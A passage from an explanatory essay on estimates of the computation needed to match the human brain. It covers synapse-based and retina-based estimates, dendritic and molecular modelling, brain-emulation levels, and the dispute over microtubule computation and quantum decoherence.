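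His estimate includes nothing for the brain's other signals. Neuropeptides spread slowly through whole groups of cells, and a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of them. Non-neuronal cells are about as numerous as neurons, but each uses only about 3 per cent as much energy. Leaving out direct electrical connections between neurons is harder to justify. They are relatively rare, but current can flow through them continuously, so a model might have to update them at every time step.

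### Why many computational neuroscientists accept simple neurons

Simple models can predict the behaviour of neurons quite well. In a 2016 talk, the neuroscientist Markus Meister described a simple model of cells in the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Its predictions had a correlation of 80 per cent with the cells' real responses to a film of natural scenes. The cells' responses to repeated showings of the film had a correlation of only 85 to 90 per cent with one another, so a better model could improve the predictions only slightly.

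Results elsewhere are more mixed. In one laboratory test, a model that sums its inputs and fires at a moving threshold predicted about 82 per cent of an interneuron's spikes but only 60 per cent of a pyramidal cell's. Interneurons act on neighbouring cells, and pyramidal cells are the main type in the cortex. Many such tests also inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites.

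A circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives fires in rhythms that control the stomach muscles, and single-compartment models reproduce these rhythms. Very different combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties produce nearly the same rhythms, which suggests that a working copy need not match every biological detail. Eve Marder, who studies the circuit, points out that most models still fail to reproduce the circuit's smooth changes from one mode of operation to another.

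Artificial neural networks provide further support, since their very simple units can perform difficult tasks when enough of them are combined. Engineers can also replace one firing function with another and often get similar results. Simple units are therefore useful for computation, but biological neurons may still do something more complicated.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Carlsmith doesn't think a shortage of computing power was the main obstacle. Still, the failure is a reason for caution, because it means no one had shown that simple neuron models were sufficient for even a very small nervous system.

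Carlsmith's impression is that a large share of computational neuroscientists with a view on the matter, perhaps a majority, would consider a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron more detailed than the brain's tasks require. This is indirect evidence, because researchers also prefer simple models for being easier to run, fit to data and understand. The evidence is also thin enough that a researcher's answer can depend largely on whether they start with a simple model and require proof that it needs more detail, or start with the full biology and require proof that some of it can be left out.

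### How much the published estimates agree

In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989), Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second to get 10^16 operations per second. Carlsmith lists similar calculations by the engineer Carver Mead, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Kurzweil and the physicist Max Tegmark. Hameroff has given a synaptic figure of 10^18 to compare with his tubulin count. The last column of the table shows each total recalculated at one spike per second.

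| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations or bits per spike | Published total | Total at one spike per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^15 |
| Mead, 1990 | 10^16 | 10 | 1 | 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Tegmark, 2017 | 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
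| Hameroff | 10^15 (implied) | 1,000 | 1 | 10^18 | 10^15 |

Mead's published total seems to contain an error, since his inputs give 10^17. Setting aside his synapse count, which is ten times the top of the usual range, the recalculated totals differ by a factor of only 25.

The highest firing rates in the table are closer to maximums than to averages. In 2005 Kurzweil again used about 200 per second, based on the five milliseconds a connection takes to reset. Hameroff's 1,000 per second allows one spike per millisecond, about as long as a spike lasts. Both figures repeat the tubulin count's error of treating a component's maximum rate as its actual rate. At one spike per second, Hameroff's synaptic figure falls from 10^18 to 10^15, and the gap between it and 10^27 grows from nine orders of magnitude to twelve. At the same rate, Kurzweil's higher estimate, which allows 1,000 calculations per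 spike for the effects of dendrites, falls from 10^19 to 10^17.

As with the tubulin estimates, the remaining agreement is only weak confirmation because the authors share a method. The synapse count does have better inputs. Researchers have counted synapses and recorded spikes in living brains, whereas the nanosecond switching of tubulin comes from theory. These inputs make the count of events more reliable, but they don't show whether each event is worth one FLOP or a hundred.

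Merkle also made an estimate that doesn't depend on the number of synapses or the firing rate. He calculated that moving a nerve impulse one millimetre takes about 5 × 10^-15 joules. If the brain can use 10 watts for this, its impulses can travel at most 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second in total. He guessed that a signal passes about one synapse per millimetre, which gives 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. Spread over his 10^15 synapses, that allows two spikes per second at each synapse, compared with the ten he had assumed.

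Another apparently separate estimate is really a synapse count. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* starts from traversed edges per second, a measure of how fast a supercomputer can follow links in a network. It puts the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 of these, then converts that range to roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s using the ratio of FLOP/s to traversed edges per second in eight supercomputers. The first range is the organisation's estimate of the number of synapses multiplied by its estimate of the firing rate. The conversion then assigns about 500 FLOPs to each spike received, a number that comes from the design of those supercomputers and has no basis in biology.

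Recent work often reuses the older numbers. Of the two 2026 papers already mentioned, Sharma's takes its range from publications of 2008 and 2021, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* relies on Carlsmith. AI Impacts says it has not substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. The agreement between these sources and earlier estimates therefore doesn't reflect new measurements of the inputs.

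### Counting time steps instead of spikes

Carlsmith's range rests on the assumption that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses need 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second. At one FLOP per update, the low end of that requirement equals the top of Carlsmith's range. Shorter steps or more FLOPs per update would raise the requirement.

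This is largely why Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom arrived at 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons in their 2008 study of brain emulation. Carlsmith notes that this figure looks low by their own method, since 10^15 components, each using 10 FLOPs per step at 1,000 steps per second, would need 10^19 FLOP/s.

Whether the extra work is necessary depends on what happens between spikes. If the synaptic weight stays the same, updating it a thousand times a second achieves nothing, and a program can skip those updates. A large cortical simulation published in 2009 updated its neurons at fixed time steps but its synapses only when spikes arrived. If learning depends on chemical changes that continue between spikes, more frequent updates may be unavoidable. Some circuits also need very fine timing. For example, neurons in the owl's hearing system respond to time differences of less than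 ten microseconds.

### An independent check from the retina

Moravec avoided counting synapses altogether. He asked how much computation it takes to do the job of the retina, then scaled up to the whole brain. The retina sends its results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Moravec treated each fibre as reporting an edge or a movement in one patch of the scene, ten times a second. In his experience with robot vision, detecting an edge or a movement took about 100 calculations:

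10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain is about 75,000 times heavier than the retina by his figures. He rounded this to 100,000 and reached 10^14 calculations per second.

Merkle made a similar calculation but used 100 detections a second instead of ten. He scaled by the number of neurons in the brain, using estimates from 10^10 to 10^12, and got 10^12 to 10^14. With the modern count of 86 billion neurons, his method gives about 10^13.

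The scaling factor is uncertain. Moravec put the weight of the retina at 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar put it at 0.4 grams, which would cut Moravec's total to about 5 × 10^12. Scaling by the number of synapses instead of weight would give 10^14 to 10^15. The brain may also do more computation per gram than the retina, which is probably less able to learn and passes signals mostly in one direction.

The estimate for the retina itself is more doubtful. Biologists have found that the retina does much more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash has failed to appear, and adjust to different levels of light. Newer artificial neural networks that predict the spikes of individual retinal cells would need roughly 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling those figures up to the whole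 brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith treats these networks as weak evidence for a higher requirement. Their designers were not trying to find the smallest network that would work, and predicting every spike may be harder than extracting the useful information from a scene. One of the networks uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict the spikes of 2,500 cells responding to a small black-and-white image. An image classifier can label larger colour pictures ten times a second with half as much computation.

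Kurzweil applied the same approach to other parts of the brain. Watts's simulation of how people locate sounds needed about 10^11 calculations per second, and Kurzweil assumed it covered a thousandth of the brain, which gives 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8, which scales to 10^15. These results fall within the lower half of Carlsmith's range, but they depend on how completely each simulation reproduced the function of the tissue it modeled.

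### What Carlsmith concludes

Carlsmith interviewed more than 30 experts before reaching his two main judgements. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and he puts the chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent. He also bases the second judgement on arguments about the brain's energy supply.

He finds the reasons to expect a lower requirement stronger than those to expect a higher one. The brain seems to use many unreliable neurons to represent a single quantity, which a digital computer can store as one number. In one study, about ten variables were enough to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. If a program could work with such variables directly, it would not need to calculate the effect of every spike.

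Carlsmith asks readers to treat the underlying numbers as tentative. He trained in philosophy, not neuroscience, and did not try to consult a representative sample of experts. He suspects that the way he found them favoured people who expect a low computing requirement. Several of them were agnostic or took much higher figures seriously.

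## The case for modelling more of each neuron's interior

Dendrites do more than carry current to the cell body, and the molecules at a synapse may contribute to learning, so a researcher can reject the point neuron model without believing that microtubules compute. If a computer has to reproduce these dendritic and molecular processes, it may need far more than the 10^17 FLOP/s at the top of Carlsmith's range. Published estimates that include them run from about 10^21 to 10^43.

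### What dendrites add

A point-neuron model leaves out where on the cell a spike arrives and which other synapses are active nearby, both of which can matter in a real neuron. The shape and electrical resistance of a dendrite affect how inputs combine, so the effect of two spikes arriving together can be larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Dendrites also contain channels that open in response to voltage and can produce local spikes. Some of these spikes reach the cell body and make the whole neuron fire, while others die out on the way but leave neighbouring branches easier to excite.

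Dendritic spikes seem to be common. In recordings from living animals that Carlsmith cites, dendrites produced about five times as many spikes as cell bodies during slow-wave sleep, and ten times as many while the animals explored. The researchers suggested that these spikes might account for most of the energy that neural tissue uses, and the brain is unlikely to use that much energy for something useless. But much of the other evidence comes from slices of tissue in a dish, and neuroscientists have little ability to measure which inputs reach a dendrite in a living brain, or when.

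Even if dendrites matter, modelling them may take little computation. Several of Carlsmith's experts thought a few extra compartments per neuron would be enough. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues tried to predict the behaviour of a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron with simple networks. A two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variance, compared with 82 per cent for a single layer. Some elaborate dendrites may compute something quite simple. Locusts jump away from approaching objects with the help of a neuron that appears to take logarithms, add and multiply, all of which a program can do directly.

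Amodei suggested a general limit on how much computation dendrites could add. In his view, much of what dendrites do is add up a group of inputs and apply a nonlinear function to the sum. Because a dendrite branches like a tree, there cannot be more of these groups than there are inputs. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs, allowing 1 FLOP for each addition and 10 for each nonlinear function. A point neuron then needs 1,010 FLOPs per time step. Dividing the inputs among ten branches raises the total to 1,120, and even giving every input its own branch would raise the point neuron's total only about elevenfold.

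This limit applies to a program that updates every input at every step. Carlsmith's own synapse estimate counts operations only for spikes, which are rare, so it starts from a much lower total. Adding a hundred nonlinear branches that need updating every millisecond could then easily multiply that total by a hundred. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was also sceptical of this kind of argument. Carlsmith concludes that dendrites are probably the largest uncertainty in the amount of computation needed to determine when a neuron fires.

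### Imitating a single cortical cell

The best-known evidence that modelling a neuron takes a lot of computation comes from Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*. They measured a neuron's complexity by how large an artificial network had to be to predict its output. The neuron was itself a computer model of a layer 5 pyramidal cell from the part of a rat's cortex that handles bodily sensation. The model divides the cell into many compartments, and each dendritic compartment has twelve kinds of ion channel.

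Beniaguev and colleagues sent random patterns of excitatory and inhibitory spikes to the model's synapses and recorded its voltage and output spikes to the nearest millisecond. They then trained networks to predict the output from the input. They first tested the method on an integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron whose charge gradually leaks away, and found that a network with a single hidden unit could imitate it.

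The pyramidal cell was much harder to model. None of the ordinary fully connected networks they tried fit it well. A temporal convolutional network, which applies the same learned filters to successive stretches of time, fit well but needed seven layers with 128 channels each. It explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the cell's voltage. Its spike predictions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.9911, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a higher chance of firing to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to a randomly chosen one without.

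Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. These channels pass current only when a neurotransmitter has bound to them and the voltage around them has already risen, so the effect of one synapse depends on activity at neighbouring synapses. The current also lasts for tens of milliseconds. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicted the cell equally well. They also tested a single branch with nine synapses and its NMDA receptors intact. The effect on the cell body depended on the order in which the synapses became active, but four hidden units were enough to capture it. Much of the complexity therefore seems to come from combining many branches.

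Carlsmith used the size of the seven-layer network to estimate a cost for the whole brain. The network takes 1,278 inputs, and each layer is charged for 35 time steps:

first layer: 1,278 × 35 × 128 = 5.7 million multiplications and additions

six further layers: 6 × 128 × 35 × 128 = 3.4 million

The total is nearly 10 million pairs of operations, or about 2 × 10^7 FLOPs, per millisecond of the cell's activity. That comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron and 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons.

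Carlsmith counts this as evidence for a high requirement, but not as strong evidence. It came from a single study, which was unpublished when he wrote and appeared in *Neuron* the following year. The network also had to predict voltage and individual spikes very precisely, and the brain's tasks may not depend on such precision. Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound on the cell's complexity, since their training might have missed a smaller network that worked as well. They released their data so that others could look for one.

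A cell can be hard to predict without being a powerful computer. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what the supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues propose testing a neuron's abilities more directly, by trying to teach a real pyramidal neuron a task that needs a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Christiano very much doubts that this would work.

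Moldwin and Segev (2020), in *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell*, have already trained a detailed model of a layer 5 cell on an easier task, sorting up to 2,000 patterns into two classes. The perceptron, an early artificial neuron that only sums its inputs and applies a threshold, was designed for such tasks. Success would therefore show only that the detailed model can handle a task that a perceptron can also handle.

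The step from one cell to the whole brain is uncertain too. Multiplying by 10^11 treats every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, although about four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. Counting only the 16 billion neurons of the cerebral cortex would reduce the total to about 3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. But human cells may be more complex than rat cells. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex and reports that networks of every depth tested predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell.

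### A much smaller model of the same cell

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used the released data to look for a smaller model. They suspected that the convolutional network was large because its design poorly matched how a neuron works. A neuron's voltage and chemistry retain the effects of past inputs, whereas a convolutional network has no memory and must reprocess a stretch of past inputs to make each prediction.

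Their Expressive Leaky Memory (ELM) neuron has a similar kind of memory. Each incoming spike leaves a trace that fades over about five milliseconds. About 20 memory units store values that fade at different rates. Every millisecond, a small network with one hidden layer uses the traces and stored values to update the memory. The model then predicts the cell's voltage and its chance of firing from the updated memory.

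The ELM neuron reached the accuracy that Beniaguev and colleagues had set as the standard, an AUC of 0.991, with about 53,000 adjustable parameters, compared with about 10 million in the convolutional network. A second version, the Branch-ELM, first adds up neighbouring inputs, as if they lay on the same dendritic branch, and needs only 8,104 parameters. Spieler and colleagues reached 0.9915 with a still smaller version that has 5,329 parameters.

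Each parameter in these models accounts for about one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, so the FLOP/s per neuron is about 2,000 times the number of parameters. The table also includes an LSTM, an older type of network with a built-in memory.

| Model of the layer 5 cell | Parameters | AUC for spikes | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 |
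| LSTM | 266,000 | about 0.991 | 5 × 10^8 | 5 × 10^19 |
| ELM neuron | 53,000 | about 0.991 | 10^8 | 10^19 |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | above 0.991 | 2 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^18 |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 10^7 | 10^18 |
| Integrate-and-fire neuron | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3 × 10^6 | 3 × 10^17 |

The estimate for the brain fell by a factor of a thousand or more between 2020 and 2023, although the simulated cell, the data and the standard of accuracy stayed the same. Most of the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s therefore reflected the network Beniaguev and colleagues chose, and the cell required far less computation.

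Better programming could reduce the computation further, as Spieler and colleagues point out. In the basic ELM neuron, all the input traces fade at the same rate, so a program could replace them with 40 running totals, one for each hidden unit, and add to these only when a spike arrives. The rest of the model needs about 1,600 multiplications and additions per millisecond, which would bring the whole brain to roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, only four times the top of Carlsmith's range.

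These experiments also support the critics of point neurons. An integrate-and-fire neuron that Spieler and colleagues trained on the data scored 0.912, meaning it wrongly ranked about one pair of moments in eleven, compared with about one in a hundred for the ELM neuron. The ELM neuron became much less accurate without its hidden layer, and it needed 10 to 20 memory units, far more than simple models have. On this evidence, a cortical cell is more complicated than a point neuron, but modelling the difference adds perhaps two or three orders of magnitude to the central value of 10^15, far fewer than the twelve needed to reach 10^27.

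Several things could change that conclusion. The simulated cell may leave out something important, and it received random inputs, whereas a real neuron receives patterns that other neurons produce. The ELM neuron reproduces a fixed cell, so the computation it needs doesn't include modelling how the cell changes as it learns. The Branch-ELM's savings depend on knowing which inputs are neighbours, and its accuracy fell when Spieler and colleagues scrambled the inputs.

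None of these experiments shows that the brain's tasks require the extra accuracy. Researchers can begin to study that by connecting ELM neurons into networks, where they can vary the complexity of each neuron and the number of neurons separately. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) uses this method to study how a neuron's complexity affects the value of arranging its inputs to match the senses.

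### Learning inside the synapse

The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers argued in a 2015 blog post that Kurzweil's estimate rested on outdated neuroscience, and that a neuron with dendritic spikes resembles a whole convolutional network with two convolutional layers. He also pointed to processes that involve no spikes. When a neurotransmitter binds to certain receptors, it starts a chain of reactions between proteins inside the cell. The reactions can switch on a gene, and the cell may then build the resulting protein into its synapses, which changes how they respond in future.

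Dettmers left most of this chemistry out of his calculation because it was too complicated. He therefore presented his estimate of the brain's computing power as a lower bound and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely. But an estimate that leaves things out is a lower bound only if everything it counts is necessary. The ELM neuron shows that a simpler model can sometimes do the same job as a network about 200 times its size.

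The computation needed to model molecular learning depends heavily on how often a program would have to update the chemistry at each synapse. If each update takes 1,000 FLOPs, updating all 10^15 synapses once a second would need 10^18 FLOP/s, and updating them every millisecond would need 10^21. Much of what neuroscientists know about lasting changes in neurons suggests that infrequent updates would be enough. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes changes to synapses that take minutes and changes to axons and dendrites that take days or weeks. However, the reactions that begin these changes can be much faster, and nobody knows how many of their details affect what the brain learns.

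The interior of a neuron could also matter for learning in ways that can be modelled without simulating molecules. Guerguiev, Lillicrap and Richards (2017), in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites*, built a network in which each neuron receives sensory information in one compartment and feedback from higher layers in another. This separation helped neurons in different layers coordinate their changes, and the network learned to categorise images better than a single-layer network did. A point neuron would mix the two signals, but a model needs only a few compartments to separate them.

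The philosopher Paul Thagard included processing by proteins and estimated that the brain performs about 10^21 operations per second. Like the tubulin count, his estimate assumes that the cell's proteins should be counted as processors. It doesn't show how many of the changes in those proteins affect the signals the cell sends.

### The ladder of emulation

In a 2008 study, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain at many levels of detail. An emulation reproduces the brain's parts and their interactions as well as its performance. The table gives Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for six levels, most of them as reported by AI Impacts and Carlsmith.

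| What the emulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Individual spikes in a network | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology: voltages and currents within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Metabolome: concentrations of the chemicals in each neuron | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

The figures rise with each level of detail because the model has more parts to follow and usually needs shorter time steps. A single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model needs about 10^6 FLOP/s. Simulating 10^11 neurons with a thousand such compartments each would therefore take 10^20 FLOP/s. A modeller could use ten times as many compartments and time steps a tenth as long without learning anything new about the brain, and the estimate would rise to 10^22 FLOP/s.

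Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for large brain simulations, gave one of the highest estimates, 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a molecular simulation. Any liquid would take a lot of computing power to simulate in that much detail, so the estimate doesn't show how much meaningful computation the brain does. A commenter on AI Impacts' page argues that simulating three large molecules and a few thousand smaller ones around them takes a powerful computer, yet the molecules do less meaningful computation than a Z80, a simple microprocessor that even an old chip can imitate perfectly.

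Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for one level of emulation detail matches Hameroff's tubulin figure of 10^27 per second, but the two estimates measure different things. Sandberg and Bostrom's is the arithmetic a computer would need to track the states of protein complexes throughout the brain. Hameroff's is the number of switches he believes the brain performs each second. If a computer needed many FLOPs to reproduce each switch, emulating them would take far more than 10^27 FLOP/s, so neither figure confirms the other.

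Sandberg and Bostrom also asked participants at a workshop on brain emulation which level of detail would be needed. The participants considered the spiking network, electrophysiology and the metabolome most plausible, and the estimates for these levels range from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. The choice of level shifts forecasts by decades. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that $1 million would first buy enough computing power for a spiking network in 2019 if prices followed the trend for supercomputers, and in 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. For the metabolome, the dates were 2044 and 2087.

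The poll is better evidence than a calculation alone, because participants said which details they thought mattered. But they were judging what a faithful emulation would need, which may be much more than a machine needs to perform the same tasks as the brain. They also had no working emulation to check their answers against.

### What recent brain simulations have measured

By 2025, researchers had used large clusters of graphics processors to run simulations that approached the human brain in scale. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, these were feasibility studies with simplified neurons. They show that a machine can handle a network of roughly that size, but not whether simplified neurons are sufficient, because nobody has a full wiring diagram of a human brain to use in the simulations or a complete recording to compare with the results.

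According to the report, memory and the speed of communication between processors limit simulations of mammalian brains more than processing power does. But a single graphics processor can now simulate an entire nervous system on the scale of an insect's.

Models of small animals have also begun to work better. Some models of *C. elegans* reproduce specific behaviours of the worm, and whole-brain models of the fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, reproduce known activity in some of its circuits. Many of these models still leave out the chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of cells. Their successes suggest that simple model neurons can reproduce some behaviour and circuit activity, although this is a much easier test than matching everything an animal does.

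According to the report, a central unresolved question is which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Experts disagree about whether reconstructing a brain neuron by neuron would be enough, or whether the model would have to include individual molecules and their changes of shape. The report recommends settling this by experiment, by collecting detailed recordings, wiring diagrams and molecular data from the same individual worms, young zebrafish and flies, and using them to find out which details a model can leave out.

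That will be difficult even in small animals. No one has recorded every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Many different models can also often fit the same passive recordings, so researchers need to stimulate or silence particular neurons and check whether a model predicts the result. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an article about the report, puts the emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

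## Laboratory evidence on whether microtubules compute

Only experiments can show whether a model of the brain has to include proteins that change shape, and several laboratories have begun to do them on tubulin. Their results are hard to set against a single figure like 10^27, because the figure combines four claims:

1. A tubulin in a microtubule has two or more distinct states.
2. It switches between them 10^7 to 10^9 times a second.
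3. Its switches affect neighbouring tubulins, so that information passes along the lattice.
4. Neurons use that information to decide when to fire or how to change.

The first two claims are enough to count physical events, but all four must be true to count operations that the brain uses. A protein might have two states but switch slowly, or switch quickly without affecting its neighbours, and signals might run along a microtubule without the cell responding. Evidence that neurons need microtubules doesn't show that they use tubulin's switching, since everyone agrees that neurons need microtubules for transport.

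### States that last and states that flicker

Tubulin has distinct states, and some of them carry information that cells use. Hameroff and Penrose point out that neighbouring tubulins can differ in the genes that encode them, the chemical tags that enzymes attach to them, and the molecules bound to them. One such molecule, the protein tau, binds at particular places on a microtubule. It apparently guides motor proteins, which haul cargo along the tube, to the correct synapse, and it is useful as a guide because it stays in place.

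The tubulin count depends on tubulin changing state millions or billions of times a second. Proteins can change shape that fast, but heat shakes every protein through many shapes. A shape can store a bit only if it lasts until something reads it.

Near-atomic-resolution images of tubulin published in the late 1990s showed a compact molecule with one very mobile part, a charged tail that extends into the cell and folds up in more acidic surroundings. Calculations based on that structure give tubulin an electric dipole more than 900 times as strong as a water molecule's, with about a fifth of it pointing along the microtubule. These properties could plausibly contribute to a switch, but a tail that moves about doesn't have two distinct positions, and a dipole can store a bit only if it can flip between two directions and stay in each.

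As first proposed, Orch OR needed tubulins to switch rapidly and coherently between two shapes. In 2009, critics compared the theory with experiments on how microtubules assemble and change, and concluded that tubulin lacks the properties such switching requires. Energy is a large part of the difficulty. The best-known change in tubulin's shape accompanies the breakdown of GTP, a molecule that supplies energy. Each repetition would use another GTP molecule, so a tubulin switching a billion times a second would use a billion GTP molecules a second. The critics also argued that no revision based on known physics could produce quantum computing in microtubules.

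In their 2014 review, Hameroff and Penrose switched from shapes to dipoles, which avoids the objection about shape but gives up the link to a change that biologists have observed in tubulin. They point out that their calculations had always used the forces between dipoles, but the claim that the dipoles flip still needs its own evidence.

The review also made the theory's conscious events much more frequent. Ma and Wang (2026) explain in *Quantum theories of consciousness* that Orch OR originally placed one every 25 milliseconds, whereas the 2014 version allows one every 10^-7 seconds. An event that short needs about 10^15 tubulins in superposition, roughly a ten-thousandth of the brain's total, but the superposition has to last only 10^-7 seconds. Brain rhythms are far slower, so Hameroff and Penrose suggest that they arise as beats, like the slow throb of two notes almost in tune.

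### How long a quantum state could last

The best-known dispute about microtubules is over how long a superposition could survive in a warm cell. Surrounding particles interact with an object in superposition and carry away information about which state it is in. This process, called decoherence, leaves the object behaving as if it were in one state or the other.

Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated the time for a "kink", a moving boundary in the microtubule where the direction of the tubulins' dipoles reverses. He imagined a kink in two places at once and worked out how soon the nearest charged atom in the surrounding fluid would end the superposition:

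time ≈ a³ × √(mkT) / (N × g × q² × s)

Here a is the distance to the charged atom, m is that atom's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature, N is the number of electron charges on the kink, g is the constant in the law of electric force, q is the charge of one electron, and s is the distance between the kink's two positions. With about 1,000 charges and a separation of at least 24 nanometres, the width of a microtubule, the formula gives about 10^-13 seconds. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would lose its superposition even sooner, in about 10^-20 seconds, because a million sodium atoms would have to be on both sides of its membrane at once.

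Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in a 2002 paper. They agreed about the firing neuron but objected that Orch OR has no kinks in superposition. In their theory each tubulin is in two states at once, separated by the width of an atomic nucleus, a few millionths of a nanometre. They also replaced the kink's charge with tubulin's dipole, because nearby charged atoms screen a charge within about a nanometre, and allowed for the way water weakens electric forces. These changes raised the estimated decoherence time to between 10^-5 and 10^-4 seconds. If the gel that Hameroff proposes kept other charges hundreds of nanometres away, the time would rise to between 10^-2 and 10^-1 seconds.

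Nearly all of the first increase comes from using a separation about seven orders of magnitude smaller than Tegmark's. Hagan and his co-authors chose it because separated nuclei contribute most to the gravitational energy in Penrose's theory. But the effect on a charged atom in the fluid depends on how far electric charge moves. The same paper assumes that when tubulin changes shape, its mass shifts by a tenth of the radius of one of its two halves, or about 0.2 nanometres. With that distance, the revised formula gives only 10^-10 to 10^-9 seconds.

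They also objected that Tegmark's formula gives longer decoherence times at higher temperatures, whereas quantum states usually last longer in the cold. *Plausibility of Quantum Coherent States in Biological Systems* (2010) repeats this objection. This is reasonable, but the revised formula has the same temperature term, so the objection casts as much doubt on the longer times that formula gives as on Tegmark's.

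Others have reached different answers. Nanopoulos and his colleague Nick Mavromatos had estimated 10^-7 to 10^-6 seconds for a kink, and *Quantum Models of Mind*, a later recalculation, gives 10^-16 seconds for tubulin's dipole. Ma and Wang attribute 10^-16 seconds to Hagan and his co-authors, whose paper gives a time at least a hundred billion times longer.

| Calculation | What is in superposition | Time before decoherence |
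|---|---|---|
| *Quantum Models of Mind* | tubulin's dipole | 10^-16 seconds |
| Tegmark | position of a kink | 10^-13 seconds |
| Revised formula with a shift of 0.2 nanometres | tubulin's shape | 10^-10 to 10^-9 seconds |
| Mavromatos and Nanopoulos | a kink | 10^-7 to 10^-6 seconds |
| Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski | tubulin's state, with nuclei slightly apart | 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds |
| The same, with a protective gel | tubulin's state, with nuclei slightly apart | 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds |

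Calculated coherence times for microtubules range over about fifteen orders of magnitude because they depend heavily on what is assumed to be in superposition and how well it is shielded. A measurement would therefore be more useful than another calculation. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale* argues that there is now enough indirect evidence to justify measuring quantum coherence in microtubules directly. *What is quantum biology?* treats it as an open question whether biologically relevant quantum effects exist over distances much longer than a few nanometres.

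The classical tubulin count needs no superpositions, so neither side's answer about them would settle whether the count is right. Tegmark concluded that a kink behaves classically, which doesn't rule out the existence of kinks.

Tegmark took the kink from a classical model in which kinks travel faster than one metre per second. At one metre per second, a kink would pass a tubulin, which is eight nanometres long, in eight nanoseconds. A continuous stream of kinks could therefore switch each tubulin about 10^8 times a second without quantum effects. That rate is within the range the count assumes, but the stream is hypothetical. Even if superpositions lasted as long as Hameroff needs, neurons might not use them.

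### Electrical resonances

The main experimental support for fast activity comes from Anirban Bandyopadhyay and his colleagues, who have measured the electrical behaviour of single microtubules taken from brains. From 2013 on, they reported resonances at kilohertz, megahertz, gigahertz and terahertz frequencies, or roughly thousands to trillions of cycles per second. According to Ma and Wang, the resonances form a repeating pattern of three groups of three.

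A resonance is a frequency at which an object responds unusually strongly, as a wine glass does to the right note. If the measurements are correct, something in a microtubule can respond at least a billion times a second, far above the few hundred vibrations a second in the observations Hameroff cited in 2001. This is relevant to the speed the tubulin count assumes.

However, the count also assumes that each tubulin performs its own operation at every tick. When a wine glass rings, its molecules move together, and a few numbers describe their motion. A microtubule that vibrates as a whole would likewise carry far less information than its number of tubulins suggests. Hameroff answers that the vibration acts as a shared clock for tubulins in different states. To support that, an experiment would have to detect the different states as well as the clock.

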